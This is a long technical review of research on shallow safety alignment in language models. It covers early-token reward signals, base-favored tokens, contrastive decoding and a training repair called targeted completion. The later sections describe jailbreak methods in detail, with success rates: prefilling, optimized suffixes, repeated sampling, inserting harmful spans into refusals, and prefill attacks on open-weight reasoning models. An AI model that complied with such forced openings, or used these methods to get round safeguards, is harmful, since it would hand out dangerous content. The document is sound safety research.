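The settled-harm explanation depends on how much of a reply a scorer needs. Reward models learn to score replies from preference data, so that data can help show how much is needed. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi and colleagues (not the group that measured the divergence curves) trained reward models on replies cut to a fraction of their length. They tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of reply pairs in which one reply is known to be better. The table gives the models' accuracy on the safety pairs, in percent.

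| Training data | Whole reply | First half | First 40% | First third | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 80.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 73.8 | 67.6 |
| RLHFlow | 67.3 | 66.2 | 64.4 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| SHP (written by people) | 79.1 | 80.5 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 75.9 |

The first half of each reply was about as useful as the whole reply, and keeping only the first quarter lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points. With Skywork, cutting replies to a quarter of their length lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 59.8% on chat pairs, but by only 2 points on safety pairs. This may be because a refusal is easy to recognize from its first sentence, but the other datasets do not show such a large difference between chat and safety.

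A quarter of a reply is often dozens of tokens, far more than the handful over which the divergence curves fall. When the same team cut UltraFeedback replies to a tenth of their length, average accuracy across four tasks (helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions) fell from 88% to about 71%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. The RewardBench tests used shortened replies for training but full replies for testing. These results show that a reward model can learn preferences from the early part of a reply, but not that it ignores what comes later.

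A more direct method is to cut responses short at test time. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) did this with classifiers trained to detect unsafe exchanges. With only the first 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the area under the precision-recall curve that they achieved with the full response. Some of that early signal comes from the request. For some of the classifiers, F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.53 to 0.54 with no response and 0.65 to 0.70 with the complete one.

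Language models that compare replies for safety can also give an opening too much weight. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology to the start of replies to 576 safety-related prompts, without changing anything else. In one example, an apology for being unable to respond is followed by a list of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory. They then asked 11 models whether the original or the edited reply was safer, or whether the two were equally safe, which was always the correct answer.

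GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the apology by a net margin of 97 percentage points, GPT-4o by 83 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 66. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points. In a more realistic comparison between replies from two different models, adding the apology to one model's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 points.

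If developers trained a model on rewards from such a judge, an apologetic opening would earn some reward even when harmful content followed. This would move harm information toward the first tokens. But Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested judges that compare two replies, and a reward model that scores each reply separately might behave differently.

Early tokens also dominate when developers train for general quality. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, 2025) compared instruction-tuned Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo models with versions trained further by DPO, and found that the KL divergence between the two versions was largest at the early tokens. They then changed DPO so that token $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.98$, for example, token 100 would count about 13% as much as the first. The new method beat standard DPO by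 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of answers to ordinary instructions.

This gain fits the idea that preferences show up in early tokens, but Shao and colleagues also attribute it to predictability, since the models in their tests already gave later tokens probabilities of up to 0.9. Their method also reduces DPO's tendency to favor long replies. The gain therefore isn't clear evidence about which tokens reflect preferences. It still gives developers a reason to put less weight on later tokens, which could make safety training shallower.

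The first third or half of a reply usually carries most of the information about which reply is better or whether it is safe. This supports the claim that late tokens in a long reply add little information about harm, but not the claim that tokens stop adding such information after the first few.

### What a fixed harm score leaves out

Young treats the harm score as fixed and known. Real training uses a reward model learned from limited data, and Young notes that this model may have its own harm horizon or become unreliable on unusual text. Whether it gives a high score to a reply that starts harmfully and then recovers depends on its training examples.

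The safety filter in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reads a reply as another model writes it and estimates at every token whether the text so far is unsafe. Once it flags the reply, the verdict is final, so a later refusal cannot undo it. If a reply opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful procedure, the label changes to unsafe where the procedure begins. With such a scorer, a harmful opening can determine the score immediately, but after a refusal the score can still change until the reply ends.

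The exact form of the zero-gradient theorem is hard to apply because the harm horizon is a single position that must hold for every possible reply. The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so there is always some chance, however small, that a refusal later turns harmful. If the scorer treats such a reply as harmful, the horizon moves toward the end of the longest reply. In practice, the bound based on harm information is more useful because it allows for rare exceptions.

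The analysis covers one reply to one fixed request. Harm information may fall at different positions for different requests, and Young gives no way to combine them into a single measure of depth. In a conversation, a model could also partly comply in one turn and refuse in the next, so the harm of the whole exchange would not depend on the first reply alone. Young points out that stopping partway can sometimes be worse than finishing with the missing context.

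The gradient formula averages over replies that the model samples, so it does not describe supervised fine-tuning or DPO on a fixed set of pairs, although Young includes DPO among the methods the analysis applies to. Lyu and colleagues' argument from predictability covers those two methods but not reinforcement learning on sampled replies.

### Shared weights and an untested prediction

The main version of Young's theory lets each position have its own parameters, so a position with no gradient stays at the base model. Real models use the same weights at every position. In an appendix, Young works out what this changes. For small $\lambda$, the weights move by approximately

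$$\theta^* - \theta_{\text{base}} \approx -\lambda\, \bar F_{\text{tot}}^{-1} \sum_{s=1}^{T} G_s$$

where $\bar F_{\text{tot}}$ is the Fisher information summed over positions. The gradients from all positions combine into one shift, so a late position with zero harm information can end up with a KL divergence well above zero.

Young calls such changes incidental and proves that beyond the harm horizon they are uncorrelated with expected harm. Two versions of the theory therefore make different predictions about late positions in harmful contexts. With separate parameters, the aligned model should match the base model there. With shared weights, its predictions should differ from the base model's, but it should be no more likely to produce a token that begins a refusal. Measuring both KL divergence and the probability of recovery at each position would distinguish the two versions.

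No published study appears to have made both measurements for this purpose. In *SAVeR²* (2026), Sun and colleagues report a KL divergence on safety data that stays high throughout the reply, and they take it as evidence of a deep change in the model's reasoning and answers. By Young's argument, this inference doesn't follow, because the same curve could come from shared weights with no gain in recovery.

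A comparison by Ma and colleagues shows that models can easily diverge late in a response for reasons other than safety training. When instructed to state a decision first, even the model without their safety training differed from an ordinary model at the first position and throughout the rest of the response, because the ordinary model started answering immediately.

Two other results are relevant to parts of the prediction. Kumar and colleagues measured late suppression of unsafe tokens, which shows that late changes can be related to harm, but they did not measure recovery. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compares against a base model and attributes the effect of a forced opening to language models' general tendency to continue a text. This fits the idea that safety training adds little ability to recover.

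Young's proof also does not establish the part of the prediction about recovery. Expected harm is constant beyond the horizon by definition, so no change in the model's predictions there can correlate with it, even one that makes refusals much more likely. The proof would still hold if, for example, training raised the probability of "I cannot" at the first position and, through shared weights, at every other position too.

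The test therefore has a third possible result, in which the aligned model differs from the base model at late positions and also recovers more often. That would mean safety training at the opening partly carries over to later positions, even without a direct gradient there. A careful test would also let the model write several sentences after the harmful opening, because a single token such as "I" can begin a refusal or continue a harmful answer.

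## Base-favored tokens: finding and finishing incomplete training

Bach and colleagues propose a way to find positions that safety training may have left unfinished and continue the training there. They look for tokens that the base model favors more than the aligned model does, treat them as signs of unfinished training, and train the model further against them. On four models, this cut the success of prefilling attacks by between half and nearly all. But the base model can also favor a token more because safety training worked, so the results don't confirm that these tokens are signs of unfinished training.

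### Finding the tokens

Formally, the base-favored tokens at position $t$ are the set

$$\mathcal{B}_t = \{\, v : p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\}$$

In the earlier two-word example, "Sure" is base-favored, because training cut its probability from 0.5 to 0.1.

The detection algorithm runs both models on the same request and partial reply, subtracts the aligned model's logits from the base model's, and returns the $k$ tokens with the largest differences. In the training experiments, $k$ is 100.

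The returned set differs slightly from the one in the definition. The algorithm always returns $k$ tokens, even if the two models are identical. It also ranks tokens by the ratio of their two probabilities, so a token that falls from one in a million to one in a billion ranks above one that falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Bach and colleagues chose $k = 100$ because the 100 highest logits cover most of what a model is likely to write next, but the 100 largest logit differences can belong to tokens that neither model is likely to write.

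The harmful contexts were HEx-PHI requests with a forced opening that steers the model past its refusal, and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions from Databricks Dolly, a public dataset. Over the first three positions, the counts were about 45 for harmful contexts and 30 for harmless ones. From position 15 onward, they were about 35 and 25.

These counts are surprisingly low given the definition. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and two different models will usually assign different probabilities to thousands of them. The counts probably cover only a small part of the vocabulary, perhaps the 100 most likely tokens. Bach and colleagues also measured how much those top 100 overlap between the models.

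The comparison also mixes two releases, with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the aligned one. According to *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025), the training data for Llama 3 end in March 2023 and those for Llama 3.1 in December 2023. Some base-favored tokens may therefore reflect the base model's newer data. The mismatch affects harmful and harmless contexts alike, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between them. The forced openings could also explain part of the gap, because they make the aligned model continue text it would not have written.

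Most base-favored tokens are punctuation and formatting. The most frequent on harmful requests and answers is an end-of-text marker, with 117 occurrences, followed by an opening square bracket (72), two kinds of line break (71 and 68), a quotation mark (63) and an ellipsis (62). "Why", "Make", "All" and "https" are further down. Bach and colleagues conclude that safety training changed the model's general style but left the change incomplete. A simpler explanation is that base models learn to write like web pages, which are full of links and brackets, and chat models learn to write like assistants. Lin and colleagues found that alignment shifts mostly stylistic tokens even on ordinary questions.

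### What the count measures

Because probabilities sum to one, a position has base-favored tokens whenever the base and trained models' predictions differ, and none when they are identical. If training had never changed the predictions at position 40, the count of base-favored tokens there would be zero, and the position would look fully trained by this indicator.

Bach and colleagues attribute the high early counts to "training contention" between the base and aligned models, and the lower late counts to gradients too weak to finish the change. They also note that the counts fall along the reply just as the KL divergence does, and treat this as confirmation that the tokens detect shallow alignment. But a low KL divergence at late positions is evidence of shallow alignment because it means that training changed little there. If the count follows the same curve, it also measures how far the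 aligned model has moved from the base model, and a high count means more change.

Even as a measure of distance, the count is crude, because it ignores the size of each difference. Suppose the base model gives each token in a five-token vocabulary a probability of 0.2. If training raises one refusal token to 0.96 and lowers the others to 0.01 each, four tokens are base-favored and the KL divergence from the base model is 1.39. If training instead lowers one harmful token to 0.01 and splits the remaining probability equally among the others, only one token is base-favored and the divergence is 0.18. Both changes make the model safer. The count is highest where training has concentrated probability on a single refusal opening, which may be why it peaks at the first positions.

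The repair provides the clearest evidence for the distance reading. A figure in the preprint version of *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* shows that the most common base-favored tokens occur more often after further training in all four models. If these tokens marked unfinished training, finishing it should make them rarer. The preprint treats the rise as a sign that the method works as designed. The rise does follow from the design, since the training lowers the logits of tokens that the aligned model already favored less than the base model did, which widens the gap. But developers can't use an indicator that rises when training succeeds to decide when to stop.

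The preprint also reports that fine-tuning on an ordinary task can interfere with detecting base-favored tokens, so its procedure for repairing fine-tuned models first moves the model back toward its original predictions. This precaution makes sense if any change to the model affects these tokens, whether or not the change concerns safety.

Other researchers interpret the same kind of difference as the effect of training. Kumar and colleagues calculate a suppression score for each unsafe token, which is positive exactly when the token is base-favored. They take higher scores as a sign of deeper alignment, and their models with higher scores also resisted prefilling attacks better. Similarly, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* protects the tokens with the largest gaps, which it finds by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model.

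*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same algorithm with the subtraction reversed. At each position of ordinary web text, it lists the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token is listed. The most frequent tokens reveal what the model was fine-tuned on, even though the text is unrelated. After one model had trained on invented documents about baking and computer code, one group of boosted tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the documents' headings. Formatting tokens can therefore appear in such a comparison simply because the training data had a particular format.

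### Amplifying the aligned model's preferences

Bach and colleagues wanted to show that base-favored tokens play a part in attacks, so they suppressed them while the model was writing. At each step, both models predict the next token, and the software subtracts a penalty from the logit of every base-favored token. The penalty is $\alpha$ times the difference between the two models' logits, so the new logit is

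$$z^{\text{new}}_v = z^{\text{aligned}}_v + \alpha\,\big(z^{\text{aligned}}_v - z^{\text{base}}_v\big)$$

This takes the change that training made to a token's score and adds it $\alpha$ more times. It is a form of contrastive decoding, which chooses tokens by comparing two models. The original version, *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), compares a large "expert" model with a small "amateur". *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) explains that this method picks the token with the highest probability under the expert relative to the amateur, but only from tokens that are reasonably likely under the expert. Without this filter, it could pick a nonsensical token because the amateur gave it an even lower probability.

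Suppose a reply has started harmfully, and the choice is between "First", which continues the answer, and "I", which begins a refusal. The base model's logits are 6 and 0, so its probability of refusing is 0.25%. Training has moved the logits to 5 and 1, which raises that probability to 1.8%, but the model would still nearly always comply. "First" is base-favored by 1, so contrastive decoding lowers its logit by $\alpha$. The probability of refusing rises to 27% with $\alpha = 3$ and to 73% with $\alpha = 5$.

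Goodfire's 2025 research update, *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, applies the same formula to all tokens. In the example, this would also raise the logit of "I", and with $\alpha = 3$ the model would refuse 88% of the time. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show that this version changes the log-odds between any two tokens linearly with $\alpha$. If training multiplied the odds of a refusal by 7, each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies them by 7 again. They push in the opposite direction, past the base model, to make a failure that fine-tuning has suppressed common enough to measure.

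Amplification has no effect where the two models agree. If training had not changed the odds of a refusal after a harmful opening, no value of $\alpha$ would change them either. An improvement under contrastive decoding is therefore evidence that training left some preference for safe responses at those positions.

Bach and colleagues forced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to begin its replies with the first four tokens of a compliant answer. This attack succeeded in 47.5% of cases with ordinary decoding and 0.2% with contrastive decoding. So after four forced tokens, the model still favored safe responses more than its base model did, though often by too little to change its output.

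*SafeDecoding* (2024) had found that models still give refusals a nonzero probability under several jailbreak attacks. The softmax guarantees this for any model, so the finding is weak evidence about training. The contrastive result is more informative because it depends on the difference between the models.

Goodfire's experiments show that amplification can reveal a preference too weak to appear in ordinary sampling. In one, a small model that was 5% of the way through a reinforcement learning run never complied with a certain harmful request in 50,000 attempts. With amplification, it complied about once in 25 attempts, which showed that training had already begun to change it. By the end of the run, the model complied about once in 100 attempts without amplification.

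The contrastive result is limited evidence about later tokens because the experiment forces only four tokens, and position five is still in the region where the aligned and base models differ most. Repeating the experiment with 40 forced tokens would test the later positions, where the theory predicts weak gradients.

An attack also counts as failed if the reply is merely garbled. Goodfire warns that stronger amplification makes text less coherent, and the right strength depends on how much the two models differ. Goodfire used an $\alpha$ of 0.3 in one experiment and 20 in another. Bach and colleagues report that scores on nine standard benchmarks mostly changed by no more than one or two points, but accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic statements, fell from 53.3% to 48.6%. Most of the nine benchmarks are multiple choice, so they do little to test whether the model's longer replies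 to harmful requests remain readable.

They also report that contrastive decoding raised the KL divergence relative to the base model from about 1.8 to 10 at the start of the reply and from about 0.5 to 6 near position 20. They interpret this as safety extending to later tokens, but a model can diverge from its base without being safer, so the fall in attack success is better evidence.

### Training the correction into the model

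Contrastive decoding needs both models in memory and runs both for every token. Bach and colleagues therefore trained the correction into the aligned model, a method they call targeted completion. The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{KL}}(\text{student}, \text{teacher}) + w \cdot L_{\text{completion}}$$

The student is the model being trained. Its training objective combines distillation, which rewards the student for matching a teacher's next-token probabilities, with a penalty on base-favored tokens, weighted by $w$.

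The teacher is a combination of the two original models:

$$z^{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\, z^{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\, z^{\text{base}}$$

This equals the aligned logits plus 0.2 times their difference from the base logits, so it is contrastive decoding on all tokens with $\alpha = 0.2$. In the example above, the teacher's logits would be 4.8 for "First" and 1.2 for "I", and its probability of refusing would be 2.7%, up from 1.8%. The formula subtracts the base model's logits, which the preprint's appendix correctly describes as extrapolation beyond the aligned model. This conflicts with Bach and colleagues' claim that the teacher retains knowledge from the base model to preserve usefulness.

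The completion loss is an L2 penalty, meaning that it adds up squares. For the set $M$ of the 100 tokens that the detection algorithm returns, it is

$$L_{\text{completion}} = 0.01 \sum_{v \in M} \big(z^{\text{student}}_v\big)^2$$

The penalty pulls hardest on high logits, because a logit of 10 adds 100 to the sum and a logit of 2 adds only 4. But it pulls every logit toward zero, so a base-favored token with a logit of −3 would rise and become more likely. Zero has no special meaning for a logit, because adding the same number to all logits leaves every probability unchanged. The penalty should still work as intended on tokens the model is likely to write, which usually have positive logits.

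The weight $w$ is meant to grow where training is less complete:

$$w = 0.01 \left(1 + 2\, \frac{|\mathcal{B}_t|}{|V|}\right)$$

Here $|\mathcal{B}_t|$ is the number of base-favored tokens and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With the published counts and Llama 3's vocabulary, 45 tokens multiply the basic weight by 1.0007 and 25 tokens by 1.0004, so the adaptive part barely changes the weight. If the count covered the whole vocabulary, as the definition requires, the weight could be up to three times the basic weight. It would be largest where the aligned model had concentrated its probability on a few tokens, such as the opening of a refusal, which is where safety training had worked best.

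The penalty part of the loss uses the 330 HEx-PHI requests with harmful answers, and the distillation part uses 5,000 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Each batch is 40% harmful examples. Training uses LoRA and runs for 20 passes over the data according to the main text, but 15 according to the preprint's appendix. Each pass takes about five minutes on one high-end GPU.

The harmful examples put the model in harmful contexts but contain no refusals, so the penalty, like the one on DPO's rejected replies, can produce a refusal only if the model already gives refusals enough probability in those contexts. The contrastive experiment suggests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does, at least after a short forced opening.

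Earlier work on ordinary helpfulness supports the idea that developers can finish training by extrapolating. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) extrapolated in the weights instead of the logits, moving a model's weights further in the direction that preference training had already moved them. They trained one model with DPO on different amounts of data and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

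| Preference data used | Win rate | After extrapolation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 5.8 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 8.4 |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 2.8 |

The gains were largest for models trained on 20% of the data or less, as expected if extrapolation completes unfinished training. Zheng and colleagues warn that extrapolation also amplifies side effects of training, such as a preference for long replies. This risk is greater with Bach and colleagues' method, which compares the aligned model with a pretrained base model, because the difference between the two includes everything the model learned in between, most of it unrelated to safety.

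### Results on four models

Bach and colleagues tested the trained models on 384 requests from AdvBench. They forced each reply to begin with the whole opening line that AdvBench supplies for the request, such as a sentence introducing a guide to identity theft. Human raters scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The last two columns of the table come from a different test, in which each model was first fine-tuned on harmless Dolly instructions and then given plain harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

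| Model | Prefilling attack, before | After completion | Relative reduction | Harmful after fine-tuning, before | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 | 98 | 21.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 | 84 | 25.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 | 48 | 24.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1 | 16.4 | 83 | 10.7 | 4.7 |

Both versions list a reduction of "96–98%" across model families among their contributions, but the table supports that range only for Llama-2, which was already the hardest model to attack. Qwen-2.5 still complied in 44% of cases. The attack on Llama-3.1 succeeded 14.8% of the time after completion, compared with 0.2% under contrastive decoding, but the contrastive test used only four forced tokens. Before any repair, the full opening line nearly doubled the attack's success rate on this model, from 47.5% to 90.1%.

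General abilities barely changed. Across five benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense, no score moved by more than 1.2 points on any of the four models. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model has started refusing harmless requests, which is a common side effect of training it to refuse harmful ones.

On Llama-2, Bach and colleagues also compared targeted completion with safety augmentation, which trains a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Prefilling attacks succeeded in 0.5% of cases after targeted completion and 0.8% after safety augmentation, a difference of one reply in 384. The harmful rate after fine-tuning was 4.4% for both. They also ran GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to the request. It succeeded in 0.4% of cases against targeted completion and 1.6% against safety augmentation,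 where the standard deviation over five runs was 3.6 points. The two methods are therefore about equally good on this model, and safety augmentation needs no base-favored tokens. A comparison on Qwen-2.5 would have been more informative, because there was more room for improvement.

Targeted completion also helped repair models that had lost some of their safety through fine-tuning on Dolly. The repair first trains the damaged model to match the original aligned model on math problems, then applies targeted completion. On plain harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 25.5% to 1.0% for Llama-3.1, from 24.7% to 0.5% for Qwen-2.5 and from 21.4% to 0.3% for Llama-2. SaLoRA, a method that restricts fine-tuning to protect safety, left rates of 8.1%, 3.4% and 0.0% for the same three models. The repaired Llama-3.1 also kept most of what it had learned from Dolly.

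Prefilling attacks succeeded in 44.5% of cases against a repaired model, compared with 78.4% for the damaged model and 47.4% for the original. The repair brought the model back to about the same level as the original, which was shallowly aligned, though Bach and colleagues describe this as the recovery of deep alignment.

### The claim about reasoning

Qwen-3 can write out its reasoning before it answers. Bach and colleagues sorted its replies to the prefilling attack by whether they were harmful and whether they contained explicit reasoning about safety.

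| Reply | Before | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with reasoning | 136 | 35 |
| Harmful, without reasoning | 233 | 28 |
| Safe, with reasoning | 9 | 196 |
| Safe, without reasoning | 6 | 125 |

The paper emphasizes that safe replies with reasoning increased 22-fold, from 9 to 196, and concludes that deeper alignment leads to better reasoning about safety. But safe replies of any kind increased 21-fold, from 15 to 321, so the share with reasoning barely changed, from 60% (9 of 15) to 61% (196 of 321).

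The share of all replies with reasoning did rise, from 37.8% to 60.2%. Most of that rise came from the increase in safe replies, which contained reasoning more often than harmful ones. If the share within each group had stayed the same while the number of safe replies grew to 321, the overall share would have reached about 56%, though this estimate is rough because there were only 15 safe replies before training. The rest of the rise came from harmful replies, where the share with reasoning rose from 37% to 56%, which is hard to count as an improvement in safety.

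Bach and colleagues also describe a shift from reasoning after harmful content to reasoning that prevents it. Their four categories show whether a reply contains reasoning, but not where it appears. A reply in which the model reasons first and complies anyway falls into the same category as one in which it complies and then expresses doubts.

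## How jailbreaks reach the undertrained positions

A jailbreak is a method of getting an aligned model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks only have to get a harmful answer started, because the model then continues it much as its base model would.

Lyu and colleagues describe this state with a margin. At a given point in a reply, they compare the probability of a harmful continuation $h$ with that of a refusal $r$:

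$$\Phi = \log p_\theta(h \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the model gives a certain refusal a probability of 0.5 at the start of a reply, and a harmful sentence of the same length 0.001. The margin is ln(0.001/0.5) ≈ −6.2. If the probabilities a few harmful tokens later are 0.01 and 0.3, the margin is ln(0.3/0.01) ≈ 3.4, and the model will probably continue the harmful reply. An attacker can raise the margin by changing the request $x$, by writing part of the reply $y_{<t}$, or by sampling many replies until one happens to start with harmful tokens.

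### Three attacks on one model

Qi and colleagues ran three such attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and graded the replies as in their other tests.

| Attack | Test set | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1 |
| Prefilled opening, 10 tokens | HEx-PHI | 51.5 |
| Prefilled opening, 20 tokens | HEx-PHI | 56.1 |
| Prefilled opening, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0 |
| Optimized suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5 |
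| Optimized suffix | AdvBench | 65.6 |
| Repeated sampling | HEx-PHI | 54.9 |
| Repeated sampling | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 |

The most direct route is prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the first $k$ tokens of the reply and the model predicts token $k+1$ as if it had generated them. This skips the positions where safety training changed the model most. Qi and colleagues tested the attack with tokens from the prepared harmful answers they had used for their divergence curves.

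The success rate follows the shape of those curves. Five harmful tokens produce almost three quarters of the rate that 40 produce, and the last 20 add less than a percentage point. Even after 40 harmful tokens, the aligned model answers harmfully less often than its base model. The base Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the same requests harmfully with no forced opening, and the rate would probably be higher with one. Some resistance therefore survives at position 41, although it fails more often than it works.

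Attackers who can edit only the request can add an optimized suffix to it, such as one found by GCG. The search optimizes only for a compliant opening, not for the harmful answer that should follow, because a short opening is an easier target. This method would mostly fail against a model that reliably recovered from bad starts, so Qi and colleagues take its success as a sign of shallow alignment.

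That inference is reasonable but incomplete, because the suffix stays in the context after the opening and may also make the later harmful tokens more likely. The test does not separate the two effects. The rates are also close to a worst case. Because the search sometimes fails to find a working suffix, Qi and colleagues ran it ten times per model and averaged the three most successful runs. The 36.5% is also not directly comparable to the prefilling results, because the suffix test included Llama's official safety instructions in the prompt and the prefilling test did not.

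Repeated sampling relies on the rare replies in which the model does not open with a refusal, and it requires no control over the reply or clever wording. For each request, Qi and colleagues drew replies under 20 temperatures and under 29 settings of two other parameters that limit which tokens the software may pick. An automatic scorer then selected the most unsafe reply.

A small chance of a harmful reply grows quickly over repeated attempts. If each reply has the same chance $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. Assuming the settings were varied one at a time, there were 49 attempts per request, and a success rate of 54.9% corresponds to a $p$ of about 1.6%. This figure is rough because requests differ a lot in how often they produce a harmful reply.

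Recovery from a bad start matters a great deal in the repeated-sampling attack, which succeeds 55% of the time over 49 attempts. If sampled bad starts lead to harm as often as prefilled ones, about 42% of the time, the model must start badly in nearly 4% of its replies. If it started badly just as often but only 3% of those replies became harmful, the success rate would fall to between 5% and 6%. Shallow alignment makes each bad start far more likely to lead to harm, though it doesn't cause the bad starts in this attack.

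### A harmful span inside a refusal

The attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat all target the start of the reply. Lyu and colleagues asked whether attacks need to target that position. Their random insertion attack cuts off an ordinary refusal to a harmful request at a random point, adds a short harmful span, and lets the model continue. Prefilling is the special case in which the cut comes before the first token.

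Insertion succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter Google model. Longer spans generally worked better, but Lyu and colleagues report that even 10 harmful tokens could redirect a refusal. Their most useful comparison uses a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they trained further on plain refusals. The table gives success rates in percent for the same amount of harmful text in the two places.

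| Length of harmful text | Inserted into a refusal | At the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 76.6 | 75.3 |
| 50 tokens | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 75 tokens | 83.6 | 81.6 |
| 100 tokens | 85.8 | 84.3 |

The refusal before the harmful text gave no measurable protection, which is surprising because even a base model usually keeps refusing once its reply has begun with a refusal. The model seems to continue in the direction of the most recent text, even when earlier text in the reply points the other way.

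Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth does not fully describe the weakness. The shallow account partly predicts their result, since the aligned model differs least from its base model at late positions, where most insertions land. But the result also shows that making refusals longer or firmer at the start can't be relied on to keep the rest of the reply safe. It exposes a gap in how researchers measure depth as well, because divergence curves and prefilling tests follow harmful answers from their first token. A model could learn to recover at every position of such an answer and still fail when harm appears after 100 tokens of refusal, because that is a different context at the same position. Retraining against forced openings does leave some of this weakness in place.

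The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because the test checks only for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. If the model went back to explaining why the request is dangerous without repeating a refusal phrase, the test would count the reply as unsafe. This error should be more common after an insertion, because the model has already refused once.

The cut is also random, so some insertions follow only a few tokens of refusal, and Lyu and colleagues do not break the results down by position. But if the cuts are spread evenly, an overall rate of 76.6% means that at least 53% of insertions in the second half of a refusal succeeded, even if every insertion in the first half did. Late insertions therefore work often, at least by the keyword measure.

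Inserting text into the middle of a reply gives an attacker few new options, because anyone who can do that can also write the reply's opening, which works about as well. The attack is mainly useful for testing what the model has learned.

### Prefilling on newer open models

Much of the evidence above comes from the smallest version of Llama-2, a model from 2023. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports the largest test of prefilling so far, on 50 models whose weights anyone can download. The models came from six developers and included Llama 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7.

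Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote 23 kinds of prefilled opening with five versions of each, which gives an attacker 115 attempts per request. A reply counted as harmful only if two separate grading models agreed that it was. As a control, they sent every request 115 times with no prefilled text.

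With only the most effective kind of opening for each model, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and one version of Qwen3-Next. With all 115 attempts, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model. The exception among the large recent models was the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, at 75%.

Without prefilling, the updated DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests at least once in 115 attempts, so repeated attempts alone explain much of its result with prefilling. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the models that refused most reliably without prefilling, and prefilling explains most of its result.

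The success of a jailbreak depended on what the opening said, not only on getting past the first few tokens. Averaged over six large models, the most effective kind of opening succeeded on 73.7% of requests, while a general statement of willingness to help succeeded on only 19.6%. If the later positions behaved exactly like those of an unaligned model, the general statement should have worked much better. The opening has to make harmful content the natural continuation, which fits the idea that context matters more than position.

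Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilling with editing a model's weights to remove its refusals. With five attempts per request and no prefilled text, the edited GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful answers to 98.3% of requests, the edited ordinary version of Qwen3-Next to 91.6%, and the edited reasoning version to 78.2%. On the unedited models, 115 prefilled attempts achieved similar rates.

The quality of the answers differed more. When GPT-5.2 compared pairs of harmful replies for clarity, completeness and depth, it preferred the prefilled replies in 87% of cases for GPT-OSS, but the edited models' replies in 86% and 92% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models. A prefilled Qwen3-Next model therefore complies about as often as a model without safeguards, but its answers tend to be of lower quality. Weight editing can damage a model's general abilities, so this comparison doesn't isolate the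 effect of the remaining safety training.

### Models that reason first

With reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues usually placed the forced text at the start of the reasoning instead of the answer. Successful attacks on the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi models typically produced the harmful material in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. They counted these cases as successes because the reasoning often contained organized instructions that an attacker could read. Grading only the final answer would give much lower success rates.

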